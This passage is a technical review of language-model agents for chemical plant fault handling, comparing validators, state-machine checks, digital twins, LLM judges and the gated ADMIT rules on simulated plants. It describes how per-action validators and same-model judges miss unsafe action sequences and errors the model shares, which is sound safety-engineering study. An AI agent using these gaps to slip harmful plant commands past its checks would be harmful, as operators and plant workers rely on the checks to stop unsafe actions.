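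The simulation has 41 measurements and 12 variables that a controller can adjust. It is a demanding test because it is unstable without control. It shuts down if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, or if the liquid in any of three vessels leaves its permitted range, which for the stripper is 1 to 8 cubic metres.

Schall's other two scenarios, a polymerisation reactor and a dryer, had the most extreme results. In the better one the model did not hallucinate, and in the worse one 70% of its runs produced safety violations. Across four levels of context, labelled B0 to B3, each added component of the system improved performance.

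To test the validator, Schall wrote 43 proposals, many deliberately faulty, and the validator caught every invalid one. In another study of 50 model runs, the model proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, and the validator again caught all invalid proposals of the types it covers.

The rates of unsafe proposals are far above the 1 in 10,000 assumed in the earlier reactor calculation, but that figure covered hours of normal operation and these scenarios are faults. Suppose the reactor has 20 faults a year and, pessimistically, that every unsafe proposal would drive it to a trip limit. To meet the target of one accident in 10,000 years, the validator would have to stop 99% of unsafe proposals if the model makes them in 10% of faults, and about 99.9% if it makes them in 70%.

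### What 100% recall leaves out

Recall is the share of invalid proposals that the validator rejects. It does not measure how many valid proposals get through, so a validator that rejected everything would score 100%.

Schall limits the result to "covered failure modes", meaning structural errors that the P&ID can expose and actions on the forbidden list. For these, 43 cases are a reasonable test of the software. A lookup that fails to find a tag today will fail to find it every time. But the 43 cases are not a sample of the mistakes that models make in plants, because Schall crafted them. What matters to a plant is a product:

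share of harmful proposals stopped = share covered by the checks × recall on that share

A validator with perfect recall catches every error it was built to detect, so the share of harmful proposals it stops equals the share its checks cover. The original reactor calculation required it to stop 97.7%. If the checks cover only 90%, the accident rate is 4.4 times the target. None of the published tests measured this coverage for a working plant.

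It is easy to construct harmful proposals outside the types these checks cover. Suppose the reactor is fed continuously during a batch, and the model responds to a high temperature by lowering the setpoint from 150 to 140 °C. The controller exists, the control system can change its setpoint, and 140 °C is within the permitted range. The cooling valve moves towards open, which is its fail state. No downstream equipment loses its flow, and no sensible engineer would forbid cooling a hot reactor.

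The feed keeps coming, however, and it reacts more slowly in a cooler vessel. If the reaction rate halves with a drop of 10 degrees, the amount of unreacted feed in the vessel eventually doubles. Say that at 150 °C this feed could heat the mixture by 18 degrees if the cooling failed. The reactor would peak at 168 °C, just below the trip temperature. At 140 °C the unreacted feed could heat it by 36 degrees, to 176 °C. The reactor is therefore closer to a runaway, even though its temperature reading is lower. *OperAItor* (2026) notes that a command can name a known controller, respect its setpoint range and still make the process worse. Simulating the action first could reveal this, as could requiring evidence about the unreacted feed before the agent may act.

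Checking actions one at a time can also miss problems that arise when the model takes several in a row. Alhazmi tested three language models in four configurations, each for 39 episodes of the Tennessee Eastman process. A validator checked the range, size and frequency of every change, and for many actions it also ran a simulation. Three of the 156 episodes ended in a trip, even though every action taken in them had passed the validator.

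One of these episodes began with a feed disturbance that would have corrected itself, so the correct response was to do nothing. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead diagnosed a compound fault, switched on protective control loops, cut production and moved setpoints. Each step was permissible by itself, but together they upset the liquid levels, and after 16.5 hours the stripper had drained to its lower limit. Alhazmi concludes that future validators should examine the plant's whole trajectory as well as the next action.

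The same experiment gives reason to doubt how much a validator contributes. Claude Sonnet 5, set to reason at length, kept the plant within limits in all 39 episodes, while basic control alone failed in 15. Alhazmi then removed the validator, and the model still succeeded in all 39. The validator had rejected only three proposals in the original run, and carrying them out did no harm.

The two systems allow different mistakes, which may explain why this result is so far from Schall's 10% to 70%. Alhazmi's model could choose only from nine setpoints, two protective functions, four prepared procedures, doing nothing and shutting down. It had no way to name a valve, so it could not invent one. A narrow menu like this may be more useful than a check on free text, because it prevents a whole class of errors that the check would have to detect. Still, 39 successes in a row are compatible with a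 true failure rate of up to about 7%, so the result does not show that a plant could do without the validator.

### Who sets the limits

A validator needs numbers as well as drawings, and engineers don't always have them to hand. Zeng, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach*, had a language model supply them. Their process is hydrodealkylation, which turns toluene and hydrogen into benzene and methane at high temperature. OpenAI's o3 received a short description of the plant and proposed limits for four operating variables. The same prompt, run five times, gave different answers:

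| Trial | Reactor inlet temperature | First separator temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870–950 K | 310–330 K |
| 2 | 873–973 K | 300–340 K |
| 3 | 820–980 K | 290–390 K |
| 4 | 800–950 K | 330–420 K |
| 5 | 773–1,023 K | 298–368 K |
| Average | 827–975 K | 306–370 K |

Zeng and colleagues used the averages. The average for the reactor is close to the 773 to 977 K reported for industrial practice. They found no published ranges for the other three variables. The answers for the fourth variable, a pressure drop, were more consistent, but the prompt had given a maximum for it.

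Averaging is defensible for finding a reasonable region to search, but it is a poor way to set a safety limit. When the trials' upper limits differ, their average is higher than at least one of them. If the true maximum is 950 K, the average is 25 K too high. Using only the range common to all five trials would be more cautious. That range is 873 to 950 K for the reactor, but only a single temperature, 330 K, for the separator. Neither method removes a mistake shared by all five trials.

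Using the averaged limits, a group of language-model agents searched for the best operating conditions in a simulator. They finished in under 20 minutes, while an exhaustive search of 10,000 combinations took 10.5 hours. Their lowest cost was 2.3% above the lowest that the conventional methods found, and their highest yield was 6% below the conventional methods' highest.

An optimiser tends to push a process against its limits, so a wrong limit can easily become the temperature at which the plant runs. Here, both conventional methods found the lowest cost at a reactor inlet temperature of 827.2 K, which was the lower limit that came from o3. The agents found their highest yield at 975.0 K, 0.2 K below the upper limit.

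The plant description that o3 wrote alongside its limits contains a clear hallucination. The reaction gives off heat, and in this design nothing heats or cools the reactor, so the gas must leave hotter than it entered. But o3 wrote that the gas leaves a few kelvin cooler, "because the reaction is exothermic". At the stated feed rate and conversion, the reaction releases about 24 kW, which by a rough estimate would heat the gas by more than 100 K. The optimisation did not limit the outlet temperature, but someone who believed the description might think that an inlet limit of 975 K keeps the whole reactor below 1,000 K.

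A heat balance like the one used earlier for diagnoses would catch this mistake, and newer models may not make it. A safety limit still needs a source that an engineer can check, such as the vessel's design rating. Zeng and colleagues tried having the model take limits from documents, but it failed to produce them for every variable, possibly because of how the documents were formatted. Letting a model draft the limits seems reasonable if a person then traces each number to its source. Their framework also uses a language model to compare proposals with the limits, which seems unnecessary because one line of ordinary code can compare two numbers.

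### From a requirement to a controller

Engineers can compute a controller that provably obeys a written requirement, instead of checking actions one by one. The difficulty is translating the requirement into a form that software can use. Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) used a language model for this translation in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, a project led from UCLouvain in Belgium.

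Their requirements are of a type called reach-avoid. Starting from a permitted state, the system must reach a target set T at some time t_f, and it must stay out of a forbidden set O on the way:

x(t_f) ∈ T, and x(t) ∉ O for all t < t_f

Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t. For the reactor, T could be 148 to 152 °C and O could be everything above 165 °C.

A program called Dionysos then computes the controller. It divides the possible states into a grid of cells. For each cell and control input, it works out every cell the system could move to next, including some it may never reach. It then searches for inputs that lead to the target and avoid the forbidden cells whichever move occurs. Because the calculation includes every possible move, the guarantee also holds for the continuous system, provided the equations describe that system correctly.

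Bayat and colleagues tested the method on a bicycle that had to steer around obstacles, not on a chemical plant. They described each of 20 environments in three wordings, for a total of 60 tasks. The result was correct in 7 tasks when GPT-4o planned the route itself, and in 34 when it only translated the description into code for Dionysos. Adding a second GPT-4o agent to check the code raised the 34 to 39.

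The paper's headline figure is a rise from 20% to 80% in the share of environments solved, counting an environment as solved if any one of its three wordings worked. Counted by task, the rise is from 12% to 65%. With both agents, the method solved 16 of the 20 environments in at least one wording but only 10 in all three, so success in six of them depended on how the request was phrased. The other four failed in every wording.

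The code never contained a syntax error. Every failure was an error of meaning, such as an obstacle in the wrong place, and Dionysos will still compute a controller that is valid for the wrong obstacles. The checking agent blocked most of the faulty code but missed a few cases. When the two agents exchanged more rounds of feedback, the first sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid enough to pass the second agent's check, so the researchers allowed only two rounds. They acknowledge that the approach as a whole "lacks formal guarantees". The proof starts from the formal specification and does not cover the translation that produced it.

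Even a faithful translation can guarantee less than a plant needs. The formula above forbids the set O only until the system reaches its target, so a reactor that heated up to 150 °C and then ran away to 200 °C would satisfy it. An engineer would have to require that the temperature stay below 165 °C at all times, and only someone with some familiarity with the notation would notice that the formula does not. Since the specification is only a few lines long, having an engineer review it before Dionysos runs would take little time.

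The method is also hard to apply to large systems. The bicycle has three state variables, so a grid with ten intervals for each has 1,000 cells. The Tennessee Eastman simulation has 50 state variables, so the same division would produce 10⁵⁰ cells, far more than any computer could store. Dionysos offers ways to divide the states into fewer cells, but for now the method looks better suited to a single vessel with a few variables than to a whole plant.

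## Testing recovery plans in a state machine and a simulator

A finite state machine describes a plant in much less detail than Dionysos does. It lists a few operating modes, called states, such as filling, mixing and draining, and the transitions allowed between them. It is short enough for a language model to read, and a simple program can check a plan against it.

Since 2024, a group at Imperial College London, later joined by Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, has built fault-handling agents in which a language model proposes a way out of a fault and software tests the plan in a state machine or a simulation. If the plan fails, the model tries again. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) had already proposed that models should suggest plans and external critics should vet them.

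### A state machine as a safety envelope

Consider a tank that mixes six cubic metres of resin and normally drains through valve V1. A small bypass pump can also empty it through a side outlet, but only when the stirrer is off, because the stirrer draws air down to that outlet. (The tank and its figures are hypothetical.) Its state machine has six states and seven transitions:

| From | To | Condition |
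|---|---|---|
| Filling | Mixing | Level above 80% |
| Mixing | Draining | V1 opens on command |
| Mixing | Holding | None |
| Holding | Bypass draining | Stirrer stopped, bypass pump ready |
| Draining | Empty | Level below 5% |
| Bypass draining | Empty | Level below 5% |
| Empty | Filling | V1 closed, bypass pump off |

The table works as a safety envelope because it forbids everything it does not list. A plan is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and it is legal only if, for every step i,

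(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) ∈ T and g(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is true

Here T is the set of permitted transitions, and g is the condition on each one, which engineers call a guard.

Suppose V1 sticks shut while the tank is mixing. The language model receives the table, the current state and the fault, and proposes Mixing → Bypass draining → Empty. The table has no transition from Mixing to Bypass draining, so the checking program reports that this step failed and that only Draining or Holding can follow Mixing. The model's second plan is Mixing → Holding → Bypass draining → Empty. This plan is legal because all three transitions exist, the stirrer stops during Holding, and the bypass pump is ready.

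A plan that the state machine allows can still be useless. If the bypass pump moves two cubic metres an hour, emptying the tank takes about three hours. If the resin starts to set after two hours, it will leave a solid block in the tank. This state machine doesn't track time, so only a simulation of the flow, or a time guard written by an engineer, would reveal the problem.

### Propose, simulate, reprompt

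Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the loop in three lines:

p = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h)

â ~ π(· | p)

z = V(x, â, K, M)

The function Φ assembles the prompt p from the plant's state x, the detected fault f, the relevant facts R from a store of plant knowledge K, and the history h of earlier rejections. The language model π then samples a proposed action â. The validator V returns a verdict z using M, which is either a state machine or a digital twin (a simulation kept in step with the plant). If V rejects the action, the software adds the reason to h and runs the loop again. Once the attempts run out, a fallback takes over.

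The tutorial recommends telling the model which limit its plan broke, by how much, and on which actuator, because the model then needs fewer attempts to reach an acceptable plan than if it is told only that the plan failed. This is plausible, though the tutorial gives no figures. Checking a plan against a state machine takes almost no time, so the model can retry many times, but a simulation is slower and allows only a few retries. The tutorial also suggests stopping when the model keeps making the same kind of mistake, instead of always using up a fixed number of attempts.

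Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language model where existing rules already cover the problem, where the possible faults are few, or where the plant must react within milliseconds. This advice arguably applies to the resin tank, since an ordinary search program would find the legal path immediately. A language model is more useful when the fault description is vague, or when someone has to decide how much production to give up.

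### Finding a path

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested path finding by itself. They generated 20 random state machines at each of ten sizes, from four states with four transitions up to 25 states with 300. Each model had to find a path from a fault state to normal operation, with up to five reprompts. These are the results for the largest machines:

| Model | Valid at first attempt | Valid within five reprompts | Average reprompts | Average time |
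|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 100% | 0.25 | 4.3 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 100% | 0.35 | 3.0 s |
| Llama 3.2, a small open model | 25% | 30% | 3.6 | 37 s |

The two GPT models also found a valid path in every smaller machine. Llama's retries mostly failed because it proposed paths it had already tried, despite instructions in the prompt to avoid them. Vyas and Mercangöz classify this as a lapse in following instructions rather than a hallucination, because the prompt contained everything the model needed.

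The perfect scores are less impressive than the size of the machines suggests. A machine with 25 states has 600 possible transitions, and the test machines included half of these, so a route of one or two steps almost always existed. The resin tank has only seven of its 30 possible transitions, and its recovery takes three steps. Real plants are probably more like the tank, because most pairs of operating modes in a real plant have no direct connection.

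Newer models plan far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 planning tasks, some of which need hundreds of steps. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Finding a path through a plant's state machine should therefore no longer be the main difficulty. However, even Gemini left 115 tasks unsolved, and Corrêa and colleagues still checked every plan with a validation program because a language model does not guarantee a valid plan. The conventional planners typically needed only seconds on one processor core.

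### Controlling a heater

A state machine doesn't model physics, so the group also tested whether language models could control a temperature. In the earliest experiment, from 2024, Vyas and Mercangöz had a model switch a small heater on below 25 °C and off above 27 °C for 40 minutes (*Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*). A second model call checked each decision, and a third revised the rejected ones. This experiment did not yet use a digital twin.

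Reprompting helped the weakest model most, raising GPT-3.5's share of correct decisions from 60% to 85%, compared with a rise from 99.6% to 99.8% for GPT-4o. But the temperature was outside the range almost half the time under GPT-4o, compared with 40% of the time under GPT-3.5. Slow answers explain part of the poor control, at least for GPT-4, which made a decision only about every 19 seconds while the previous command stayed in force. GPT-4o decided about every four seconds, so the switching rule is probably also a cause, because a heater that switches off only above 27 °C will overshoot even if every decision is correct.

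The 2025 study used two heaters, with a fan blowing on one of them, and asked the models to hold their average temperature at a setpoint. For comparison, it used a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard type in process plants:

u = K_P·e + K_I·∫e dt + K_D·de/dt

Here u is the command to the heater, e is the gap between the setpoint and the measurement, and an engineer tunes the three constants. The controller reacts to the present error, to the error accumulated so far and to how fast the error is changing. The table gives the average error in degrees:

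| Controller | Real heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | not tested | 1.88 |

Vyas and Mercangöz describe their controller's performance as similar to PID's. That is fair for the real heaters, where GPT-3.5's error was 35% larger than PID's, but not for the simulation, where it was three times as large.

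On the real heaters, an answer took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, although each command was meant to cover only 30 seconds. The heaters kept running on the old command while they waited. By the time the software reprompted the model, the new readings no longer matched the situation the model had planned for, which led to more reprompts and longer delays. The simulated heaters paused while the model worked, so the simulated results don't include the effects of these delays.

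The models also made errors in physics. One model gave both heaters equal power even though one heater was already hotter. Others ignored heat losses or solved the heat equation in a single large step. In one comparison, the model predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees between seconds 3 and 30, when the correct rise was 0.5 degrees.

The heater's properties, which were in the prompt, show that the mistake that mattered was leaving out heat losses. The heater weighs four grams and needs two joules to warm by one degree, so the predicted rise corresponds to about 0.28 watts with no losses. At that temperature the heater loses about 0.24 watts to its surroundings, which leaves only 0.04 watts to warm it. If the model had included the losses, taking one large step would have caused an error of less than a tenth of a degree. Current models would probably include the losses, but a simulator does so every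 time, so it makes sense to leave the calculation to the simulator.

### Giving the model the facts of the plant

A model also needs a description of the system it controls. Gill and colleagues compared ways of describing a simulated mixing module with a clogged pipe, where the right response was to increase the pump's power. Given a plain-text description, GPT-4o took all 15 expected actions correctly and needed one reprompt. Given the module's simulation code instead, it took 12 correctly, needed six reprompts and used five times as many tokens.

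Plain text works for one module, but a description of a whole plant could be too long for a prompt. In *From Detection to Action* (June 2026), Vyas, Gill and colleagues instead stored the facts in a knowledge graph and gave the model only the part it needed. The graph resembles the one software builds from a P&ID, but it also has nodes for functions, operating states, faults and limits.

An ontology defines which kinds of nodes and relations the graph may contain. It might specify that an actuator belongs to a component and a component carries out a process step. The ontology here, CPSMod, combines several engineering standards, and engineers can reuse it from plant to plant. The facts about each plant have to be entered separately, which the tutorial calls the main cost of deployment.

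When the monitoring software reports a failing pump, a prewritten query starts at the affected process step, follows the relations to the relevant states, transitions, guards and limits, and adds that part of the graph to the prompt. The model then chooses a target state. Another query finds the actuators linked to that state, and the model is called again to generate commands for them. Ordinary software does the monitoring, simulation and validation, whereas in the 2024 experiment language models checked each other.

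### The mixing module

The framework's first test was a simulation of a mixing module in a Hamburg laboratory. Three tanks fill in turn and then empty one after another into a fourth, using a main pump or a bypass pump. Switching to the bypass is the right response to a clogged main line, a leak or a faulty main pump, but an overreaction to a faulty sensor.

GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs, ten for each of five faults, and needed no reprompts. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of 50. The paper's totals of 60 and 51 apparently include ten runs without a fault. A run took 33 seconds on average with GPT-4.1-mini and 41 seconds with GPT-4o-mini, although a single call to either model took only two or three seconds.

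GPT-4o-mini failed five times when the main pump was degraded. It chose the right state but also switched on the degraded pump. It failed four times on the sensor fault because it chose the bypass unnecessarily. Neither model left out an actuator the plan needed.

Vyas and colleagues credit the knowledge graph for this, though they report no runs without it. They propose restricting the model to the actuators that belong to the chosen state. Since the graph already lists those actuators, ordinary software could look them up, which would prevent the error with the degraded pump.

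### The stirred-tank reactor

The other test used a continuous stirred-tank reactor, a vessel in which reactants flow in and products flow out continuously while a stirrer keeps the contents uniform. Researchers often use it to test control methods because its reaction gives off heat and its variables affect one another. Three PID controllers hold the inlet flow, liquid level and temperature at their setpoints by adjusting an inlet valve, an outlet pump and a cooling valve. The agent may change only these setpoints.

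Fouling shows why this plant needs a simulation. As deposits build up in the cooling jacket, the temperature controller gradually opens the cooling valve fully. After that, the reactor heats up regardless of the temperature setpoint. The agent would be permitted to request a lower temperature, but the request would have no effect. It has to reduce the inlet flow instead, so that less reactant enters and the reaction gives off less heat. The plant then makes less product but stays within its limits.

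| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fouled cooling jacket | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Weak outlet pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average time per run | 52 s | 43 s |

With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two reprompts on average to find working setpoints. GPT-4o-mini never recovered in runs where it needed a reprompt. Vyas and colleagues conclude that reprompting corrects slips but does not help a model that cannot work out which actions the fault still allows.

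Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The monitoring software also identified the fault for the models, which may be the hardest part in a real plant. But both models were small and are now outdated, so a current model would probably do better on the same tests.

### When no plan passes

All of the group's frameworks hand control to a safety system or a human operator if the model finds no acceptable plan, but the early experiments did not. Gill and colleagues used a program that sent the model's current action to the simulated plant once the reprompts ran out, even though the validator had just rejected it. The 2025 study took the last path or the best heater setting available. This is harmless in an experiment, but in a plant it would remove the protection when the model was performing worst.

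The 2026 reactor tests had a proper fallback, a fixed policy that took over when the reprompts ran out. Vyas and colleagues count runs that used it as failures even if the plant kept operating. The six failures with the stuck cooling valve therefore mostly show how often the model would have needed the fallback, rather than how many accidents occurred.

The agent also needs a time limit, as noted earlier, and the process determines how long it can be:

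time for the agent ≤ time until the trip − time the fallback needs

Suppose the reactor from the earlier examples is at 160 °C and heating by one degree a minute. It will reach the trip temperature of 170 °C in ten minutes. If the fallback is to cut the feed, which takes four minutes to stop the rise, the agent has six minutes to find a recovery plan. At 90 seconds per proposal and simulation, that allows four attempts.

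Doing nothing is a safe fallback only if the plant can stay as it is. The resin tank can't stay in Holding indefinitely, because the resin sets there after two hours. An engineer would have to prepare a different fallback in advance, such as adding a solvent.

### What a passing simulation proves

Passing a simulation shows only that a plan was acceptable in that model, over that period, and starting from the software's estimate of the plant's state. In the earlier example, when the agent lowers the reactor's setpoint from 150 to 140 °C, the cooler reactor slowly accumulates unreacted feed, which could heat it sharply if the cooling failed. A simulation of the plan alone would show the temperature settling at 140 °C, and the plan would pass. The simulation has to include a cooling failure to reveal the danger.

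It also has to run for long enough. Say the amount of unreacted feed approaches its new level with a time constant of one hour. Relative to the starting amount, it is then

N(t) = 2 − e⁻ᵗ

with t in hours. The original amount could heat the mixture by 18 degrees, so if the cooling fails and the feed stops at time t, the temperature peaks at 140 + 18·N(t):

| Cooling fails after | Peak temperature |
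|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 165 °C |
| 1 hour | 169 °C |
| 2 hours | 174 °C |

When a simulation ends with a cooling failure after 30 minutes, the reactor stays below the trip temperature, so the plan passes. The same failure at about 66 minutes or later would trip the reactor.

The starting state matters just as much. Plants often have no instrument that measures unreacted feed, so the digital twin has to estimate it. If an operator overfed the reactor earlier and it contains 50% more unreacted feed than estimated, the peak temperature after 30 minutes is about 170.5 °C instead of 165 °C, and the plan should have failed even the short test.

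The reactor experiments could not reveal errors in the digital twin, because the simulated plant also served as its own twin. *OperAItor*, a more recent benchmark from the same laboratory, also tests plans on an exact copy of the simulated plant, over 30 minutes. The success rates therefore measure how often a model finds a plan that the simulator accepts, not how often an accepted plan would work in a real plant.

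The PID controller's average error was 3.6 times larger on the real heaters than on the simulated ones, even though heaters are among the simplest devices to model. Changing room conditions probably account for some of the gap, but a plant has disturbances too. Engineers can allow for a known amount of model error by tightening the limits a plan must stay within.

Faults that nobody has modelled are a harder problem, and they were the main reason for using a language model. But as Vyas and colleagues acknowledge, the digital twin can test a plan only against faults already built into it. If the fault is new, the simulated plant has a different fault or none, so passing the test is little evidence that the plan will work on the real plant.

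The tutorial recommends comparing the real plant with the prediction throughout a slow action. In the overfed reactor, the extra feed would release about 50% more heat than the twin predicted, and the heat balance on the cooling water could show this within minutes. The agent could then stop and hand over to the operator well before the half hour was up.

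## Five ways of checking an agent compared on one simulated plant

Each check described so far was tested with its own plant, faults and language models, so the results are hard to compare. In *OperAItor*, from November 2026, Vyas and Mercangöz ran an agent through the same 20 fault scenarios with each of five arrangements for checking its proposals, including one with no check.

### The plant and its protection

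The simulated plant makes acetone. Isopropanol enters a heated, stirred reactor at 100 kilomoles (kmol) an hour, or about six tonnes, and 70% of it breaks down into acetone and hydrogen. The hydrogen leaves through a vent valve. The liquid goes to a distillation column, where the acetone boils more easily than the leftover isopropanol and rises to the top as vapour. A condenser turns the vapour back into liquid, which collects in a vessel called the reflux drum. One pump returns 80 kmol an hour from the drum to the column, which improves the separation, and another sends 73 kmol an hour out as product.

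This reaction absorbs heat, so the plant does not have the runaway problem of the reactor in the earlier examples. Instead, its vessels can overfill or run dry, and pressure can build up when gas or vapour cannot leave. The plant is hypothetical. Real plants run this reaction in the gas phase at much higher temperatures, and Vyas and Mercangöz changed the reaction rate so that it would work in a liquid at 63 °C.

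Eight ordinary controllers run the plant, with 22 alarms and a standby for each of the five pumps. Eleven interlocks protect it:

| Variable | Interlocks that let the plant continue | Interlocks that stop the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 75 °C | none |
| Reactor pressure | 4.00 bar | 4.35 bar |
| Liquid in the reactor | below 20 or above 72 kmol | none |
| Liquid in the reboiler, which heats the bottom of the column | below 12.1 kmol | above 51.8 kmol |
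| Liquid in the reflux drum | none | below 10.6 or above 45.4 kmol |
| Column pressure | none | 1.35 bar |
| Liquid on the column's lowest tray | none | below 0.3 kmol |

These limits were chosen for the benchmark and do not come from a hazard study. The interlocks read the simulation's true values instead of the instrument readings, so a bad sensor can mislead the controllers and the agent but can't disable the protection, as the shared thermometer did in the earlier example.

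The agent has roughly the powers of a control-room operator. It can change the setpoint of any of the eight controllers, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. One plan may combine up to three commands. The agent cannot move a valve directly, retune a controller or alter an interlock.

A command passes through four stages on its way to the plant:

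controller → agent → interlock → physical valve

Suppose the reactor pressure is rising, and the pressure controller signals the hydrogen vent to open to 40%. The agent lowers the pressure setpoint, which raises the signal to 60% (both percentages are assumed). At 4.00 bar, an interlock overrides this signal and commands the vent to open fully. But in one of the benchmark's faults, the vent can't open beyond 20%, so it opens only that far even though the interlock's command is correct.

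### The five configurations

In every configuration, a statistical monitor detects the fault, a diagnosis step ranks possible causes, and the model receives the relevant part of a knowledge graph before it proposes a plan. An ordinary program then rejects malformed commands and setpoints outside the permitted range. The configurations differ in what happens next. In those with a validator, the model gets up to four attempts per decision.

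Without a validator, the software sends the first plan that the plant's interface can execute.

In the second configuration, another call to the same language model acts as judge. The judge receives the proposal, the readings, the diagnosis and written criteria, such as whether the action suits the suspected fault and moves the process in the right direction, but it runs no simulation. It may share the errors of the model it reviews, a concern that research outside process control gives some support. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges tend to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, especially when both models belong to the same family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), on medical questions, found that every judge favoured its own model's answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges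 did.

The third configuration uses a digital twin, which copies the current state of the plant and simulates each plan for 30 minutes. It also simulates doing nothing. A plan passes if it clears the alarms and other signs of the fault for at least two minutes without crossing an interlock limit or setting off a serious new alarm. In one set of runs, the first proposal passed in only 3% of decisions. When no plan passes, the software ranks plans that avoid a trip highest or, if all of them trip, the one that trips latest. It then sends the best plan if that plan beats doing nothing, and checks again ten minutes later.

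The two remaining configurations use ADMIT, short for Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions, which Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, describe in detail. Here the agent has to submit a form with each action, and fixed rules check the form in a series of gates:

| Gate | What the rules check |
|---|---|
| T0, record | The form is complete and its references exist |
| T1, evidence | The cited readings are in a trusted log and support this kind of action |
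| T2, hazard | The form names the relevant hazard |
| T3, authority and procedure | The agent may take this action in the current operating mode, and has followed the written steps |
| T4, consequence | A 30-minute simulation shows no unacceptable loss of safety margin |

The fourth configuration stops at T3 and the fifth includes T4. Readings, alarms and pump states count as evidence, but the model's own diagnosis does not. To change a setpoint, for example, the agent must cite a relevant measurement and confirm that someone has verified it and that the controller is in automatic mode.

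A good result at one gate cannot make up for a failure at another. Misra and colleagues calculate an overall score, with a 20% weight on authority and procedure, only for proposals that pass every gate. An otherwise perfect proposal that exceeded the agent's authority could still score 80% under an ordinary weighted average, but ADMIT gives it no score. A model also cannot gain authority by arguing that the situation requires it. In one of the distillation cases, the right answer is to hand the problem to someone with more authority.

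Gates T0 to T3 don't predict what an action will do. A harmful setpoint change with complete and truthful paperwork can pass all four.

### The safety margin in numbers

T4 needs a single number for how close the plant is to a trip. For a variable v with an upper limit, the margin is

m_v = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

and for a lower limit the signs reverse, so that the margin is always 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. The plant's margin m is the smallest of these:

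m = min_v m_v

T4 compares the lowest margin during the next 30 minutes under the plan with the lowest margin if nobody acts. It rejects the plan if

lowest m with the plan < lowest m without it − 0.2

It also rejects any plan that would cross a protective limit.

Suppose the column pressure, which is normally 1.00 bar and stops the plant at 1.35 bar, stays the tightest variable throughout. If it would peak at 1.14 bar without action, the lowest margin is (1.35 − 1.14) / 0.35 = 0.60. A plan that lets it peak at 1.20 bar has a lowest margin of 0.43. The loss is 0.17, so the plan passes. A peak of 1.22 bar gives a margin of 0.37 and a loss of 0.23, so T4 rejects the plan. For this variable, the rule allows an action to raise the peak by up to 0.07 bar.

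Using the smallest margin keeps the rule simple but hides some damage. Suppose the pressure margin stays at 0.60 while a plan drains the reflux drum until the drum's margin falls from 1.0 to 0.45. The plant's margin drops only from 0.60 to 0.45, so the plan passes, even though the drum has lost more than half of its margin.

Losses can also add up, because each decision starts a new comparison from the plant's current state. Five actions that each reduced the margin by 0.19 would use up 95% of it without breaking the 0.2 rule. The check on protective limits would intervene only when the simulation showed a crossing within half an hour. Alhazmi found the same weakness in a validator that looked at one action at a time.

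The rule about protective limits can block a helpful plan. If the plant will trip in seven minutes and a plan would delay the trip to 25 minutes, T4 rejects the plan because the limit is still crossed within the 30 minutes. The digital-twin configuration would send it. The extra 18 minutes might give an operator enough time to fix the problem, so the stricter check is not always safer.

### What happened in 500 runs

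Half of the scenarios have one fault and half have two or three. The first fault always begins ten minutes into the run. To decide when the faults should end, Vyas and Mercangöz first ran each scenario without intervention. If the plant stopped, they set the faults to last until at least ten minutes after that moment. The agent therefore has to keep the plant running until the faults end and for at least an hour afterwards, but it does not have to repair anything.

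The comparison used two decision schedules. Under repeated decisions, the agent could act every five minutes for as long as the monitor detected a fault. Under event-driven decisions, it acted once per fault episode and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. GPT-5 nano ran under both schedules, and three small open models ran only under the event-driven one. Each of these five combinations of model and schedule ran with five configurations in 20 scenarios, for a total of 500 runs.

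Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With an agent, it stopped this many times:

| Model and schedule | No validator | Judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
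| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every agent, checked or unchecked, did better than no agent. The validators made a clear difference for only two models, the one that acted repeatedly and the weakest one. Mistral did equally well with every check, and Qwen did slightly worse with T0–T3 than with no checks.

The judge did badly in the same two rows. Under repeated decisions, it approved some plans that led to trips and rejected others that might have saved the plant. A reviewer that makes both kinds of mistake can easily be worse than no reviewer, because each rejection deprives the plant of a chance to recover.

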